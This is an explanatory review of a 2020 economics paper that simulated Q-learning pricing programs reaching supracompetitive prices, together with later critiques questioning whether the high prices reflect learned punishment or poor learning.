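# Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello's 2020 paper on collusion by pricing algorithms

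## The simulated market and the programs that set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, was published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2020. It reports computer simulations of a small market in which learning programs, one for each firm, repeatedly set prices in competition with each other. The authors wanted to know whether such programs can learn to collude without being instructed to and with no contact except through the prices they post. Prices ended up well above the competitive level, and the authors concluded that the programs had learned to collude.

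Pricing software was already common when Calvano and colleagues began their study. Airlines and hotels had used it for decades, and the paper cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Older programs applied rules that a programmer had written. Newer ones can learn a pricing rule from scratch by trying prices and recording what each one earns.

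This matters for competition law because the law looks for agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that courts read it as a ban on agreements between competitors and in practice want evidence that the firms communicated. Charging a high price is legal, even when a firm keeps it high because it expects rivals to do the same. Courts settled on communication because they cannot observe why a manager changed a price. If two managers each buy a pricing program and the programs unexpectedly collude, nobody has communicated, and Harrington argues that neither firm would be liable. Most legal scholars accept that this gap exists, though Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disputes it.

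### What counts as collusion

Calvano and colleagues take their definition from Harrington. Firms collude when they follow strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. The reward is that rivals keep their own prices high in the next period, and the punishment is that they lower them, for a while or for good. A firm that undercuts gains customers today and loses profit later. If the later loss is large enough, high prices hold without any outside enforcement. Tacit collusion is collusion that firms reach without any agreement or communication. (Lawyers often use the phrase more loosely: in *Slaying the Pricing Hydra* (2026) it covers any firm that matches a rival's price rise without a prior agreement.)

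A supracompetitive price, meaning any price above the competitive one, does not prove collusion in this sense. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby for a legal price floor, which keeps prices high without any threat of punishment from rivals. With learning programs, a more likely cause is that they have not discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. That would be little cause for concern, because a firm missing out on profit has a strong reason to replace its program, and better software would bring prices down. A firm has no such reason to replace a program that charges a high price because undercutting is in fact unprofitable.

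Earlier simulations had not separated the two explanations. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had programs choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and counted any behaviour as collusive if it raised joint profit above the one-round equilibrium level. By that standard the programs colluded, even when they had no memory of past rounds and so could not have punished one another.

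Waltman's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, reprinted the figures. With two firms, equilibrium output was 24 units, and joint profit was highest at 18. Programs without memory, at a learning rate of 0.5, averaged 20.8 units. Programs that had memory and gave weight to future profit averaged 19.6. Calvano and colleagues write that output fell even further when the programs had neither memory nor foresight, which fits the thesis's figures for four and five firms but not those for two. The two-firm figures still support their doubt about collusion, because programs without memory, which could not punish, achieved almost three quarters of the reduction in output that programs with memory and foresight did.

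Waltman and Kaymak offered an explanation and proved it for a simplified case with two firms and two output levels. Their programs experimented less often when one option looked much better than the other. While both firms kept output low, the difference between the options was large, so experiments were rare. At the equilibrium output the difference was smaller, so the firms experimented more often and eventually did so at the same time, which led them to the more profitable outcome. This kept output low on average without any role for punishment.

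Other researchers had mostly simulated price-setting in markets where firms take turns and each price stays fixed for two periods. Calvano and colleagues object that software can change prices quickly and that holding them fixed may itself make coordination easier. They had also run a game with only two prices, high and low. Harrington reports that the programs in that game used some form of collusive strategy more than half the time and priced competitively in 18.3% of cases. But a two-price game allows only one way to cooperate, so it leaves out a large part of the problem real firms face, which is settling on one high price among many.

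The study with many prices first appeared in December 2018 as a working paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*. The working paper's baseline market had different demand settings from the 2020 article's, so numbers from the two versions do not match. All figures below are from the 2020 article.

### The market

Two firms sell competing products. In every period both name a price at the same moment, customers buy, each firm collects its profit, and the next period begins. There is no final period. The share of customers who buy from firm i follows the logit formula, which economists often fit to data from real industries:

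qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here pᵢ is the firm's price, aᵢ is the quality of its product, and a₀ is the appeal of buying neither product. μ measures how different customers find the two products. When μ is close to zero, nearly everyone buys whichever product offers slightly better value, and when it is large, many customers stay with their favourite even if it costs more. A firm with unit cost cᵢ earns (pᵢ − cᵢ) × qᵢ in the period.

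In the baseline market, both firms have cost 1 and quality 2, a₀ is 0, and μ is 0.25. The discount factor δ, the weight a firm puts on profit one period ahead relative to profit now, is 0.95, so a constant profit is worth twenty times its amount per period.

Two prices serve as benchmarks, and *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives both. At the competitive price, 1.4729, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash price, neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. This price is well above cost because the products are not identical, so a firm that charges a little more keeps most of its customers. The monopoly price, 1.9250, maximises the firms' joint profit.

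At the competitive price, each firm's term in the formula is exp(2.108), or about 8.23, and the outside option counts for 1. Each firm therefore sells to 8.23/17.47 of the customers, about 47%, and earns 0.4729 × 0.471 = 0.2229. At the monopoly price, the term falls to exp(0.3), or 1.35. Each firm then sells to 36.5% of customers but earns 0.925 × 0.365 = 0.3375, which is 51% more. The last row of the table adds a case where one firm stays at the monopoly price and the other undercuts it.

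| Prices | Sales per firm | Customers who buy | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.471 | 94% | 0.2229 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.365 | 73% | 0.3375 |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.925 | 0.624 and 0.216 | 84% | 0.412 and 0.200 |

The firm that undercuts earns 0.412 instead of 0.3375 in that period, and its rival earns less than the competitive profit. If the game lasted one round, both firms would have reason to cut their prices, and both would end up charging 1.473. Repetition makes a higher price possible because a firm can respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price in the next period.

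Q-learning, the method the programs use, needs a finite list of options, so Calvano and colleagues gave each firm 15 equally spaced prices. The list runs from 1.43, slightly below the competitive price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price, in steps of about 0.039. It does not include the exact competitive or monopoly price. The nearest entries are 1.467 and 1.931, and a program that would do best at a price between two entries may alternate between them. Even the lowest entry is far above cost, and a program that picked from the list at random would charge 1.70 on average, well over the competitive price.

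### How a program learns

Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989 as a way to learn good decisions by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs, one for each action in each situation, or state. In the baseline market, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. Each firm has 15 possible prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. Each state has an entry for each of the 15 prices the program might charge next, which makes 3,375 entries in all. One period of memory is enough for a program to punish a rival's price cut, because the cut changes the state and the table can hold a different best price for the new one. The model assumes that firms observe each other's prices perfectly, which Calvano and colleagues defend by noting that sellers on Amazon can retrieve rivals' current and past prices with a simple query.

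Each period runs in the same order. The program looks up the current state and picks a price, usually the one with the highest entry in that state. It receives its profit and observes the rival's price, and the two new prices form the next state. Then it revises the entry for the price it has just charged, and only that entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest value in the next state)

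The learning rate α sets how far one new observation moves the estimate. In the paper's representative experiment, the parameter setting it studies most closely, α is 0.15. If an entry is 5.60, and the program earns 0.30 and arrives in a state whose highest entry is 5.70, the new observation is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.70 = 5.715. The revised entry is 0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × 5.715, or 5.617. For comparison, earning the competitive profit forever is worth 4.46, and the monopoly profit forever is worth 6.75.

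The second term in the bracket accounts for future profit. If a price cut brings a good profit now but leads to a state in which the rival charges little, the entries in that state will be low, and after enough visits they will reduce the entry for the cut. The rule does not use the rival's profit or joint profit, and it treats the rival's last price like any other fact about the market.

Calvano and colleagues set each starting value in the table to the discounted profit the price would bring if the rival picked its prices at random for ever. These values are the same in all 225 states. With the baseline parameters, the highest is about 6.28, for a price of 1.58 rather than the competitive price.

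A program that always charged the price it currently rated best would never find out whether another was better, so it must sometimes explore by drawing one of the 15 prices at random. The probability of exploring in period t is exp(−βt), which starts at 100% and declines. In the representative experiment β is 0.000004, so the probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after one million. Over a whole session, random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times, after which the starting value accounts for only about 3% of the entry.

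### Two programs learning at once

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that a single learner's table converges to the true long-run payoffs with probability 1 under certain conditions. The environment must be stable, meaning that the chances of each reward and each next state, given the current state and action, never change. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace.

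Two programs that learn against each other violate the first assumption. A firm's earnings from charging 1.93 depend on its rival's current and future prices, and the rival's behaviour keeps changing because it is also exploring and revising its table. By period 100,000 in the representative experiment, at least one of the two programs is still choosing at random 89% of the time. Much of what a program has recorded by then reflects pricing that its rival will later abandon. There is no guarantee that the pair will settle down, or that if they do, each will be doing the best it can against the other. Even with one learner, the simulations would not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, because α stays constant and exploration dies out.

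Calvano and colleagues therefore ran the programs and checked afterwards whether their strategies had settled. A session ends when each program's estimated best price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, or after one billion periods if that never happens. Each experiment has 1,000 sessions, which differ only in their random draws.

The authors deliberately chose this method over more powerful ones that existed in 2020. Two numbers, α and β, describe almost everything about how such a program learns. Both have a plain economic meaning, so the authors could vary them widely and see whether the result depended on them. With a neural network, they would have had to choose the number of layers and the structure of each, with no economic reason to prefer one choice over another. They add that the programs that mastered Go, chess and Atari video games have the same basic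 architecture as these simpler ones.

Their other argument, that one should study methods in common use, is weaker. Their evidence is that Q-learning is popular among computer scientists, but they concede that little is known about the software firms use. One drawback of Q-learning is that it learns very slowly, because here it revises only one of 3,375 entries in each period.

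## How far prices rose, and how this changed with the market

Nearly all sessions met the 100,000-period test of stability, usually after between 400,000 periods and several million. Calvano and colleagues then took the average profit per firm, π̄, and placed it on a scale that runs from the competitive profit πᴺ to the monopoly profit πᴹ:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Calvano et al. call Δ the profit gain. It is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1, or 100%, when they earn the monopoly profit.

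Calvano and his colleagues tested whether the result depended on a particular choice of learning parameters by trying 10,000 combinations: 100 learning rates α between 0.025 and 0.25, each with 100 values of the exploration decay β up to 0.00002. Random exploration updates each entry of a program's table about 450 times at the lowest β but only about four times at the highest, which they consider barely enough for decent learning. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. It tended to be highest when the programs explored extensively and revised their estimates slowly, but too much exploration or too slow a revision lowered it. In the representative experiment it was 85%.

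A profit gain well above zero is easy to reach in this market, so it is fairer to compare the programs' 85% with the gain from random pricing as well as with zero. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two firms picking at random from the list of 15 prices would each earn 0.2799 per period on average, a profit gain of about 50%. Two firms that both charged the list price just above the competitive one would have a profit gain of 12%. Random choice does not explain the programs' 85%, because they had almost stopped exploring by the time they settled.

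Profit also rises faster than price. Suppose both firms charge 1.78. Each firm's term in the demand formula is exp(0.22/0.25), or 2.41, so each sells to 2.41/5.82 of the customers, about 41.4%, and earns 0.78 × 0.414 = 0.323. The profit gain is (0.323 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or 87%, but the price has risen only 68% of the way from 1.473 to 1.925. Profit changes little near its maximum, so the last part of the price increase adds little profit. The 68% figure is more relevant to customers because it measures the change in what they pay.

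### Where the programs settled

In the representative experiment, the two firms ended up charging the same price in only 28% of sessions, even though they were identical.

| Outcome | Share of sessions | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 87% |
| Each firm charges a constant price, but the two differ | 36.6% | 86% |
| Prices repeat every two periods | 23.8% | 85% |
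| Prices repeat over three or more periods | 11.9% | 79% |

Calvano and colleagues suggest that the two-period cycles may occur because the programs are alternating around a price that is not on the price list. The longer cycles cost the firms more, and the authors think these may reflect how hard it is to coordinate by trial and error alone.

The price level also varied. When both firms settled on one price, the most common was 1.78, in 19% of cases. Others ended as low as 1.62, where the profit gain is no better than from random pricing, or as high as 1.97, above the monopoly price. In *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, Siegieda objects that averages hide this kind of variety. Siegieda's simulations use a market in which firms take turns, but the objection applies here too. The 85% average combines different outcomes, each of which depended on the history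 of one pair of programs.

### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues repeated the representative experiment, changing one feature at a time. The table gives the profit gain reported in the article and its online appendix, along with the number of entries each program has to learn.

| Change | Entries per program | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3,375 | 85% |
| Three firms | 50,625 | 64% |
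| Three firms, more exploration | 50,625 | 75% |
| Four firms | 759,375 | 56% |
| Memory of two periods | 759,375 | 57% |
| Third firm enters and leaves at random | about 54,000 | 57–58% |
| One firm has much lower cost | 3,375 | 71% |
| One firm has much higher quality | 3,375 | 71% |
| Demand shocks of ±0.15 | 3,375 | 80% |
| Demand shocks of ±0.25 | 3,375 | 70% |
| Products are perfect substitutes | 3,375 | 77% |
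| Linear demand instead of logit | 3,375 | 63–87% |
| Other starting values | 3,375 | 72–98% |
| Unequal learning parameters | 3,375 | 77–82% |

The four changes that enlarge the table are among those that lowered the profit gain most. Economic theory predicts that collusion is harder with more firms, but the simulations with three and four firms also made learning harder. Each extra firm multiplies the number of table entries by 15, while β stayed the same, so the programs had far less experience of each situation. With more exploration and a lower learning rate to suit the larger table, the profit gain for three firms recovered from 64% to 75%, which means about half of the fall came from poorer learning.

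The competitive and monopoly prices used to measure profit gain also change with the number of firms. With three firms, the demand formula gives a competitive price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00. If all three charge the same price, a profit gain of 64% corresponds to a price of about 1.66, which is 0.29 above the competitive price. With two firms, a gain of 85% corresponds to about 1.77, also 0.29 above the competitive price, and with four firms the gap is almost the same. Adding firms lowered prices, but by no more than it would have under competition.

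Calvano and colleagues compare these results with laboratory experiments on people. Early experiments often found tacit collusion between two sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four. Some later experiments found that three or four people can coordinate about as well as the programs did, so it is uncertain whether the programs collude better than people.

The profit gain fell to 57% when the programs remembered two periods instead of one, even though a longer memory should, if anything, make collusion easier by letting a program tailor its response to a longer history. Remembering two periods makes the table as large as it is with four firms. The authors report that more exploration restores part of the loss, as it did when they added firms.

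Random entry and exit disrupted the programs most. An outside firm joins or leaves the market with a probability of 0.1% or 0.01% per period, so it stays for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The authors attribute the disruption to the combination of a larger table and an uncertain environment. The profit gain was still 57–58%, but the programs hardly responded to a rival's price cut. When the authors forced one program to undercut for a single period, its rival lowered its price by less than 1% on average in the next period, against 13% in the baseline, and more than half of these forced cuts were profitable. The same happened with two periods of memory. A profit gain of nearly 60% can therefore occur where undercutting is usually profitable, so it is not enough to establish that the firms are colluding in the paper's sense.

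#### Unequal firms

Economists usually expect differences between firms to hinder collusion, because the firms must agree on how to divide the profit as well as how high to set prices. In the paper's most unequal case, one firm's unit cost was 0.25 and the other's was 1. At competitive prices, the lower-cost firm would make 72% of the two firms' sales. The profit gain fell to 71%, and the weaker firm benefited more. The ratio of its profit to what it would have earned under competition was 1.44 times the same ratio for its rival. Raising one firm's quality from 2 to 2.75 gave almost identical figures.

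The authors' explanation is that joint profit is highest when the efficient firm expands and the other shrinks, but the weaker firm may then earn less than it would under competition, and the programs cannot pay it compensation. They therefore settle on a division that is better for the weaker firm but leaves some joint profit unearned. If this is right, inequality between the firms changed what the programs coordinated on but did not make coordination harder. The explanation fits how profits were divided, but the authors did not test it separately.

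#### Shocks to demand

To make demand uncertain, Calvano and colleagues let a₀, the appeal of buying neither product, take one of three equally likely values each period. The programs set their prices before the value was known. If both firms charge 1.78, shocks of ±0.25 move each firm's share of customers between 32% and 46%. The profit gain was 80% with shocks of ±0.15 and 70% with shocks of ±0.25. They conclude that variable demand hinders collusion without eliminating it.

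These shocks are easier to deal with than many that real firms face. They affect both firms equally and do not last, and each program still observes its rival's price exactly, so it does not have to infer from poor sales that the rival has undercut it. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting shocks to one firm's cost or demand, as they point out. With such shocks, the other firm would need to work out whether a lower price was a response to lower costs or an attempt to take its customers.

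Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, studied programs that learn the state of demand from a common third party before they set prices. The goods were identical and demand was linear. Programs that gave high weight to future profit charged the same supracompetitive price whether demand was strong or weak. Programs that gave it medium weight charged less when demand was strong, which is when undercutting brings in the most customers.

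#### Closer substitutes and different learners

When products become more alike, undercutting wins more customers, but a price war also reduces profits more, so the net effect on collusion can't be determined from theory alone. In the simulations, the profit gain fell from 86% when μ was 0.5 to 77% when μ was 0 and every customer bought the cheaper product. With linear demand, the profit gain was lowest, at 63%, for products of intermediate similarity.

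The starting values in the programs' tables mattered more. The profit gain was 73% when these values were based on a rival that always charges the competitive price, instead of one that prices at random. It was 72% when they were based on a rival that charges the monopoly price until someone cuts their price, and the competitive price from then on. Calvano and his coauthors also tried setting every entry to 10, far more than even permanent monopoly profits are worth, and switching random exploration off. Each price a program tried then earned less than its table entry implied, so the program moved on to another and systematically worked through the whole table. The profit gain was 98%.

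Differences between the two learners had less effect. When the authors halved or doubled one program's β, or gave it a learning rate of 0.05 or 0.30 instead of 0.15, the profit gain was 77–82%. The program that revised its estimates more slowly earned more than its rival, and the one that explored more earned less. Both programs still used the same kind of Q-learning, and the authors leave open whether programs of different kinds would coordinate as well. They also tried a rule that explores promising prices more often than poor ones, and one such experiment gave a profit gain of 86%.

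Calvano and his coauthors acknowledge that they made each of these changes separately. A real market might have four unequal firms, unpredictable demand and occasional entry, and the separate results do not measure how much of the profit gain would remain under all these conditions together.

### The list of prices

The researchers chose the list of 15 prices themselves rather than taking it from a market. Den Boer and colleagues argue that the list biases prices upward, because nearly all of its entries are above the competitive price. They propose a list centred on the competitive price. Firms choosing from it at random would earn only 0.172 per period, well below the competitive profit. With such a list, the profit gain was roughly 60% or less at discount factors of 0.975 and above, and it fell steeply as the factor approached 1.

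Calvano and colleagues had run a similar check. They kept 15 prices but extended the list down to 0.99, just below cost. This put the middle of the list at about 1.48, almost exactly the competitive price, so random choice no longer favoured high prices. The profit gain fell from 85% to 61%. If both firms charge the same price, a 61% gain corresponds to a price of about 1.66, some 41% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When they widened the list in both directions, the profit gain fell only to 76%. They take the fall to 61% as confirmation that the outcome depends on the history of play. It also shows that the upward bias accounts for part of the original result, but not all.

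A longer list of prices gives two firms that cannot communicate more ways to misunderstand each other. The profit gain was 71% with 50 prices and 70% with 100, which Calvano and colleagues regard as still substantial. But a program with 100 prices has a million table entries to learn, and at the baseline β it makes only about 250,000 random choices per session, so random exploration can reach at most about a quarter of them. Calvano and colleagues note that the programs would need to explore more to learn equally well.

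Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found a much steeper fall when they trained 1,024 pairs of programs for a fixed two million periods on lists of different lengths. They measured how far the average price had risen from the competitive to the monopoly level:

| Prices on the list | Rise in price towards monopoly |
|---|---|
| 15 | 64% |
| 50 | 33% |
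| 100 | 24% |
| 200 | 23% |

The two studies agree when 15 prices are available, since a profit gain of 85% corresponds to a price about 65% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They differ when there are 100 prices. A price 24% of the way up is about 1.58, which gives a profit gain of 37%, but Calvano and colleagues report 70%. Measuring prices rather than profits therefore explains only part of the gap. The studies also trained their programs differently. Calvano and colleagues ran each session until behaviour was stable, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped at a fixed point and restarted play from a random state every 10,000 periods.

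Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the fall to the same amount of exploration being spread over more situations. Learning on the longest lists seems to have barely begun, since with 100 or 200 prices all of the pairs ended up almost exactly at 1.58, the price with the highest baseline starting value. If so, their figures are weak evidence on whether well-trained programs could coordinate on a long list. The 70% in the 2020 article doesn't settle that question either, because it came from tables that random exploration had left mostly untouched.

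The number of prices the programs can choose from can also change the kind of outcome they reach. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) simulated two firms that take turns setting prices. The programs could reach collusive equilibria when few prices were available, but as the number grew, they increasingly ended in cycles in which the two firms behaved differently, though prices were still above the competitive level.

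### Firms that change prices at different times

In all of the 2020 simulations, both firms set new prices at the same time. Shops and online sellers usually change prices for a reason, such as low stock, and rarely at the same time as a competitor. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, put Q-learning programs in the baseline market but let each firm change its price at random times. When one firm changed its price, the other did so too with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. At 1, the model is equivalent to the original.

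If a program saw its rival's current price when choosing its own, profits stayed high even when the firms never set prices at the same time. If it saw only the average price its rival had charged since the program last changed its own, profits were high only when the firms mostly set prices at the same time. When they seldom did, the profit gain was barely above that of programs choosing prices at random.

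Sellers that can check a rival's price at any moment, as on Amazon, are closer to the first case. Conjeaud and colleagues ran only 10 sessions per setting, compared with 1,000 in the original experiments, so their exact figures are less certain than the contrast between the two cases. The second case is still not competitive, because firms that choose prices at random from a list of this kind already earn roughly half of the possible profit gain.

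## Whether the high prices were held up by punishment

A high profit gain alone does not establish collusion, so Calvano and colleagues looked for evidence of punishment. They first removed the conditions that punishment depends on, then forced programs to cut their prices, and then compared each learned strategy with the best one available.

### Programs that could not punish, or had no reason to fear it

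A program without memory can't respond to a price cut, because it has no record of one. Its table shrinks to 15 entries, one for each price. The profit gain with such programs was 18.5%, according to the online appendix of Calvano and colleagues. Much of that may come from the price list, which can produce a gain of 12% even when the firms compete.

Programs that remember the last prices can punish a price cut, but the threat of punishment should not deter them if they give little weight to future profit. As Calvano and his coauthors lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95, the profit gain fell steadily, to 16% at δ = 0.35. For a rough theoretical benchmark, suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and would respond to any cut by charging the competitive price forever. A firm that makes the best one-period cut gains about 0.075 in that period and loses 0.115 in every later one, so the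 threat deters cuts only if δ is above about 0.4. The profit gain had begun to fall well before δ got that low.

When the discount factor δ fell below 0.35, profits rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and his coauthors think this happened because δ also changes how fast new information displaces old in the table, so this test altered the learning as well as the incentive. The test without memory has a similar weakness, because a table of 15 entries is much easier to learn than one of 3,375. Still, the programs with a low discount factor had the full table to learn and priced almost competitively, which is hard to explain if the baseline programs were just bad at discovering that undercutting pays.

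### What happened after a forced price cut

Once a pair of programs had settled, Calvano and his colleagues froze both learned strategies and made one program undercut the other for a single period. After that, both followed their learned strategies. The table shows a cut from 1.78 to 1.62, which is close to the most profitable one-period response to a rival at 1.78. The prices in period 2 are averages over the sessions that settled at 1.78, and the profits follow from the demand formula.

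| Period | Program that cut | Rival | Profit of the program that cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 0.253 |

The price cut raises profit by 0.032 in period 1, and the price war lowers it by 0.070 in period 2 alone. Prices then recover over several periods, and the punishment lasts about six periods on average. Over the whole future, the cut lowers discounted profit by about 3%, or roughly 0.2, which is six times the initial gain.

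The rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. Even when the forced price was 1.74, one step below 1.78, both programs dropped to about 1.55 in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this was punishment, because prices that were only drifting back to their resting point would not first move further away from it. They also point out that the program that made the cut kept its own price low in that next period, although its rival had been charging 1.78.

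The article reports that more than 95% of price cuts were unprofitable, while the online appendix gives 93.6% for the same experiment. Across the 10,000 combinations of learning parameters, harsher punishment was correlated with a higher profit gain (0.76). In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original Fortran code into Python and found the same profit gains and price wars.

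The programs never used permanent punishment, the textbook threat against price cuts. Calvano and his coauthors attribute this to random exploration, which would eventually have triggered such punishment and trapped both programs at low prices, so only strategies that returned to high prices after a cut could last.

### Whether each program was doing the best it could

A one-period price cut is only one of many ways to depart from a learned strategy, so Calvano and colleagues held one program's strategy fixed, calculated the true value of each price to the other program in each state, and compared the best choices with the learned ones. They did this both for the states that recur once prices have settled and for all 225 states.

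In 50.5% of sessions, both programs were playing a best response in the recurring states. The share was 67% where prices were constant, 29% where they alternated between two values, and under 3% where they followed longer cycles. Programs that were not playing a best response lost only 0.2% of discounted profit on average. In many cases the ideal price lay between two prices on the list and the program had picked the worse of the two. Over all 225 states the average loss was 1.8%, and programs very rarely played a best response in every state. The authors concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little from a trained program.

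### A counterexample with two prices

Den Boer and colleagues accept that prices fall and recover after a forced cut, but deny that this pattern shows collusion. They reduce the market to two prices, a low competitive price and a high monopoly price. Each firm earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the firm with the low price earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180.

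In their example, both firms charge the low price if firm 1 alone charged it in the previous period. Otherwise, both charge the high price.

If firm 1 is forced to cut its price, it gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304 in that period. In the next period both firms charge the low price, and firm 1 loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146. Both then return to the high price. The cut is therefore unprofitable if δ × 0.1146 > 0.0304, or δ > 0.265. At δ = 0.95, the example easily passes the forced-price-cut test.

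Now suppose firm 2 is forced to cut its price instead. Under their strategies, neither firm reacts, so both charge the high price in the next period and firm 2 keeps its extra 0.0304. It could keep charging the low price and earn 0.3679 every period, 9% more than it earns by cooperating. Firm 2's strategy is therefore not a best response to firm 1's, even though a test that forced only firm 1 to cut would have found a punishment.

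The example proves that the pattern can't establish collusion in an individual pair, but it weakens the overall results less. The two programs in the baseline market are interchangeable, so if lopsided pairs like this one were common, about half of the forced cuts would have gone unpunished, but in fact over 90% of the cuts lost money.

Den Boer and colleagues also simulated Q-learning with these two prices. In 43% of 1,000 runs, the programs reached an equilibrium in which each firm responds to a price cut with a low price. In 53% they reached no equilibrium. Yet by the end both firms were charging the high price about 75% of the time, which means many of the high prices occurred without such an equilibrium. It is uncertain how far this result applies to 15 prices, because a program with only two prices has far fewer ways to respond to a cut.

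### The same reaction to a price rise

If the price war serves to deter undercutting, one would expect it to follow price cuts but not price rises. Epivent and Lambin found that price rises set off the same kind of price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this in 1,024 trained pairs of programs. When they raised one program's price to the monopoly level for one period, the other program's price fell from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and then both prices recovered.

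In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), their reply to critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that this is still collusion, because a firm that threatens to charge the competitive price for ever after any departure from the agreed price would also react to a rise. They admit they find it puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error. They are right that reacting to price rises doesn't make undercutting any more profitable. But such reactions weaken the argument that the programs' behaviour looks like punishment, since a program that responds to a price rise much as it does to a cut is not singling out undercutting.

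The recovery of prices can also be interpreted in two ways. In 92% of the original sessions, prices returned to their usual level from all 225 states. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 89% of their pairs, but concluded that if prices return from every state, we can't tell from their return after a price cut why they returned. When they filled tables with random numbers, prices still returned to their starting point in 70% of trials, though this took about 14 periods instead of five. Whether punishment deters undercutting therefore depends on how much profit a firm loses while prices recover, not on the recovery itself.

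To test whether the programs responded to the threat of punishment, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each one with a scripted opponent that cooperated until the first price cut and then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut the opponent. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the programs had never met that opponent and had stopped learning, so they could not learn how much profit a price cut would lose them.

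### The best possible plan against a trained rival

In 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced price cut and found, in agreement with the original, that it lost money in 92% of pairs. They then held each program's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable plan its partner could follow over all future periods. Their more serious finding was that this plan earned, on average, 17.5% more than the partner's learned strategy. Both programs were playing an exact best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

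Part of the gain came from their shorter training. They trained five more pairs until behaviour was stable, as in the 2020 experiments, and the average gain was 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but 10.4% is still about fifty times the original 0.2%.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. One measure is whether a program would profit from changing its price once and then returning to its learned strategy. Another is whether any complete plan would do better than that strategy, including plans that never return to it. If no single change is profitable in any of the 225 states, no plan is either. But the 0.2% covers only the few states that recur after prices have settled, and a plan can lead to other states, where a single change might be profitable.

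Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival's table prescribes 1.93 whenever the rival charged 1.93 and the other firm charged 1.66 in the previous period. Once in this state, the other firm could charge 1.66 for ever and earn about 0.41 per period, against 0.323 at the usual price of 1.78. Even if it earned only the competitive profit for five periods to get there, the plan would yield 7.38 in discounted profit, 14% more than the 6.46 from staying at 1.78. A single price cut would never reveal this, because the firm's own learned strategy would take prices straight back to 1.78.

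Small mistakes in unusual states can add up in the same way. The gain from a plan is the discounted sum of the gains from each single change along its path. With δ = 0.95, a gain of 0.9% in every period adds up to 18%. If the original average loss of 1.8% over all states refers to single changes, it is easily large enough to allow the 2026 result.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the original test as a check of single price changes, after which the program returns to its learned strategy. The article supports this reading because it describes solving a system of linear equations, and the equations would not be linear if the program picked the best price in every later period. However, the online appendix defines the loss by comparison with the maximum payoff from a best response, which would include every possible plan. A full best response can also be found by solving several linear systems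 in turn. The single-change reading fits the numbers better, but it will remain unconfirmed until someone reports what the original code, which is public, calculates.

The new figures limit how far punishment can explain the high prices. Punishment makes a simple price cut unprofitable, so a firm that tried one would have reason to stop. But it does not make the learned strategy the best available, and by the paper's own reasoning, a firm missing 10% or more of its profit has a motive to replace its program. Finding the better strategy would be hard in practice, because the calculation uses every entry of the rival's strategy and assumes that the rival never learns again.

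### High prices without punishment

Other researchers have proposed ways Q-learning can reach high prices without deterrence. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attribute the high prices to the updating rule. Because a program updates one entry at a time, its estimates for other prices can stay wrong for a long time. In their simulations, programs that gave no weight to future profit still charged high prices. When the programs also calculated what each untried price would have earned and updated all the entries together, prices fell to the competitive level.

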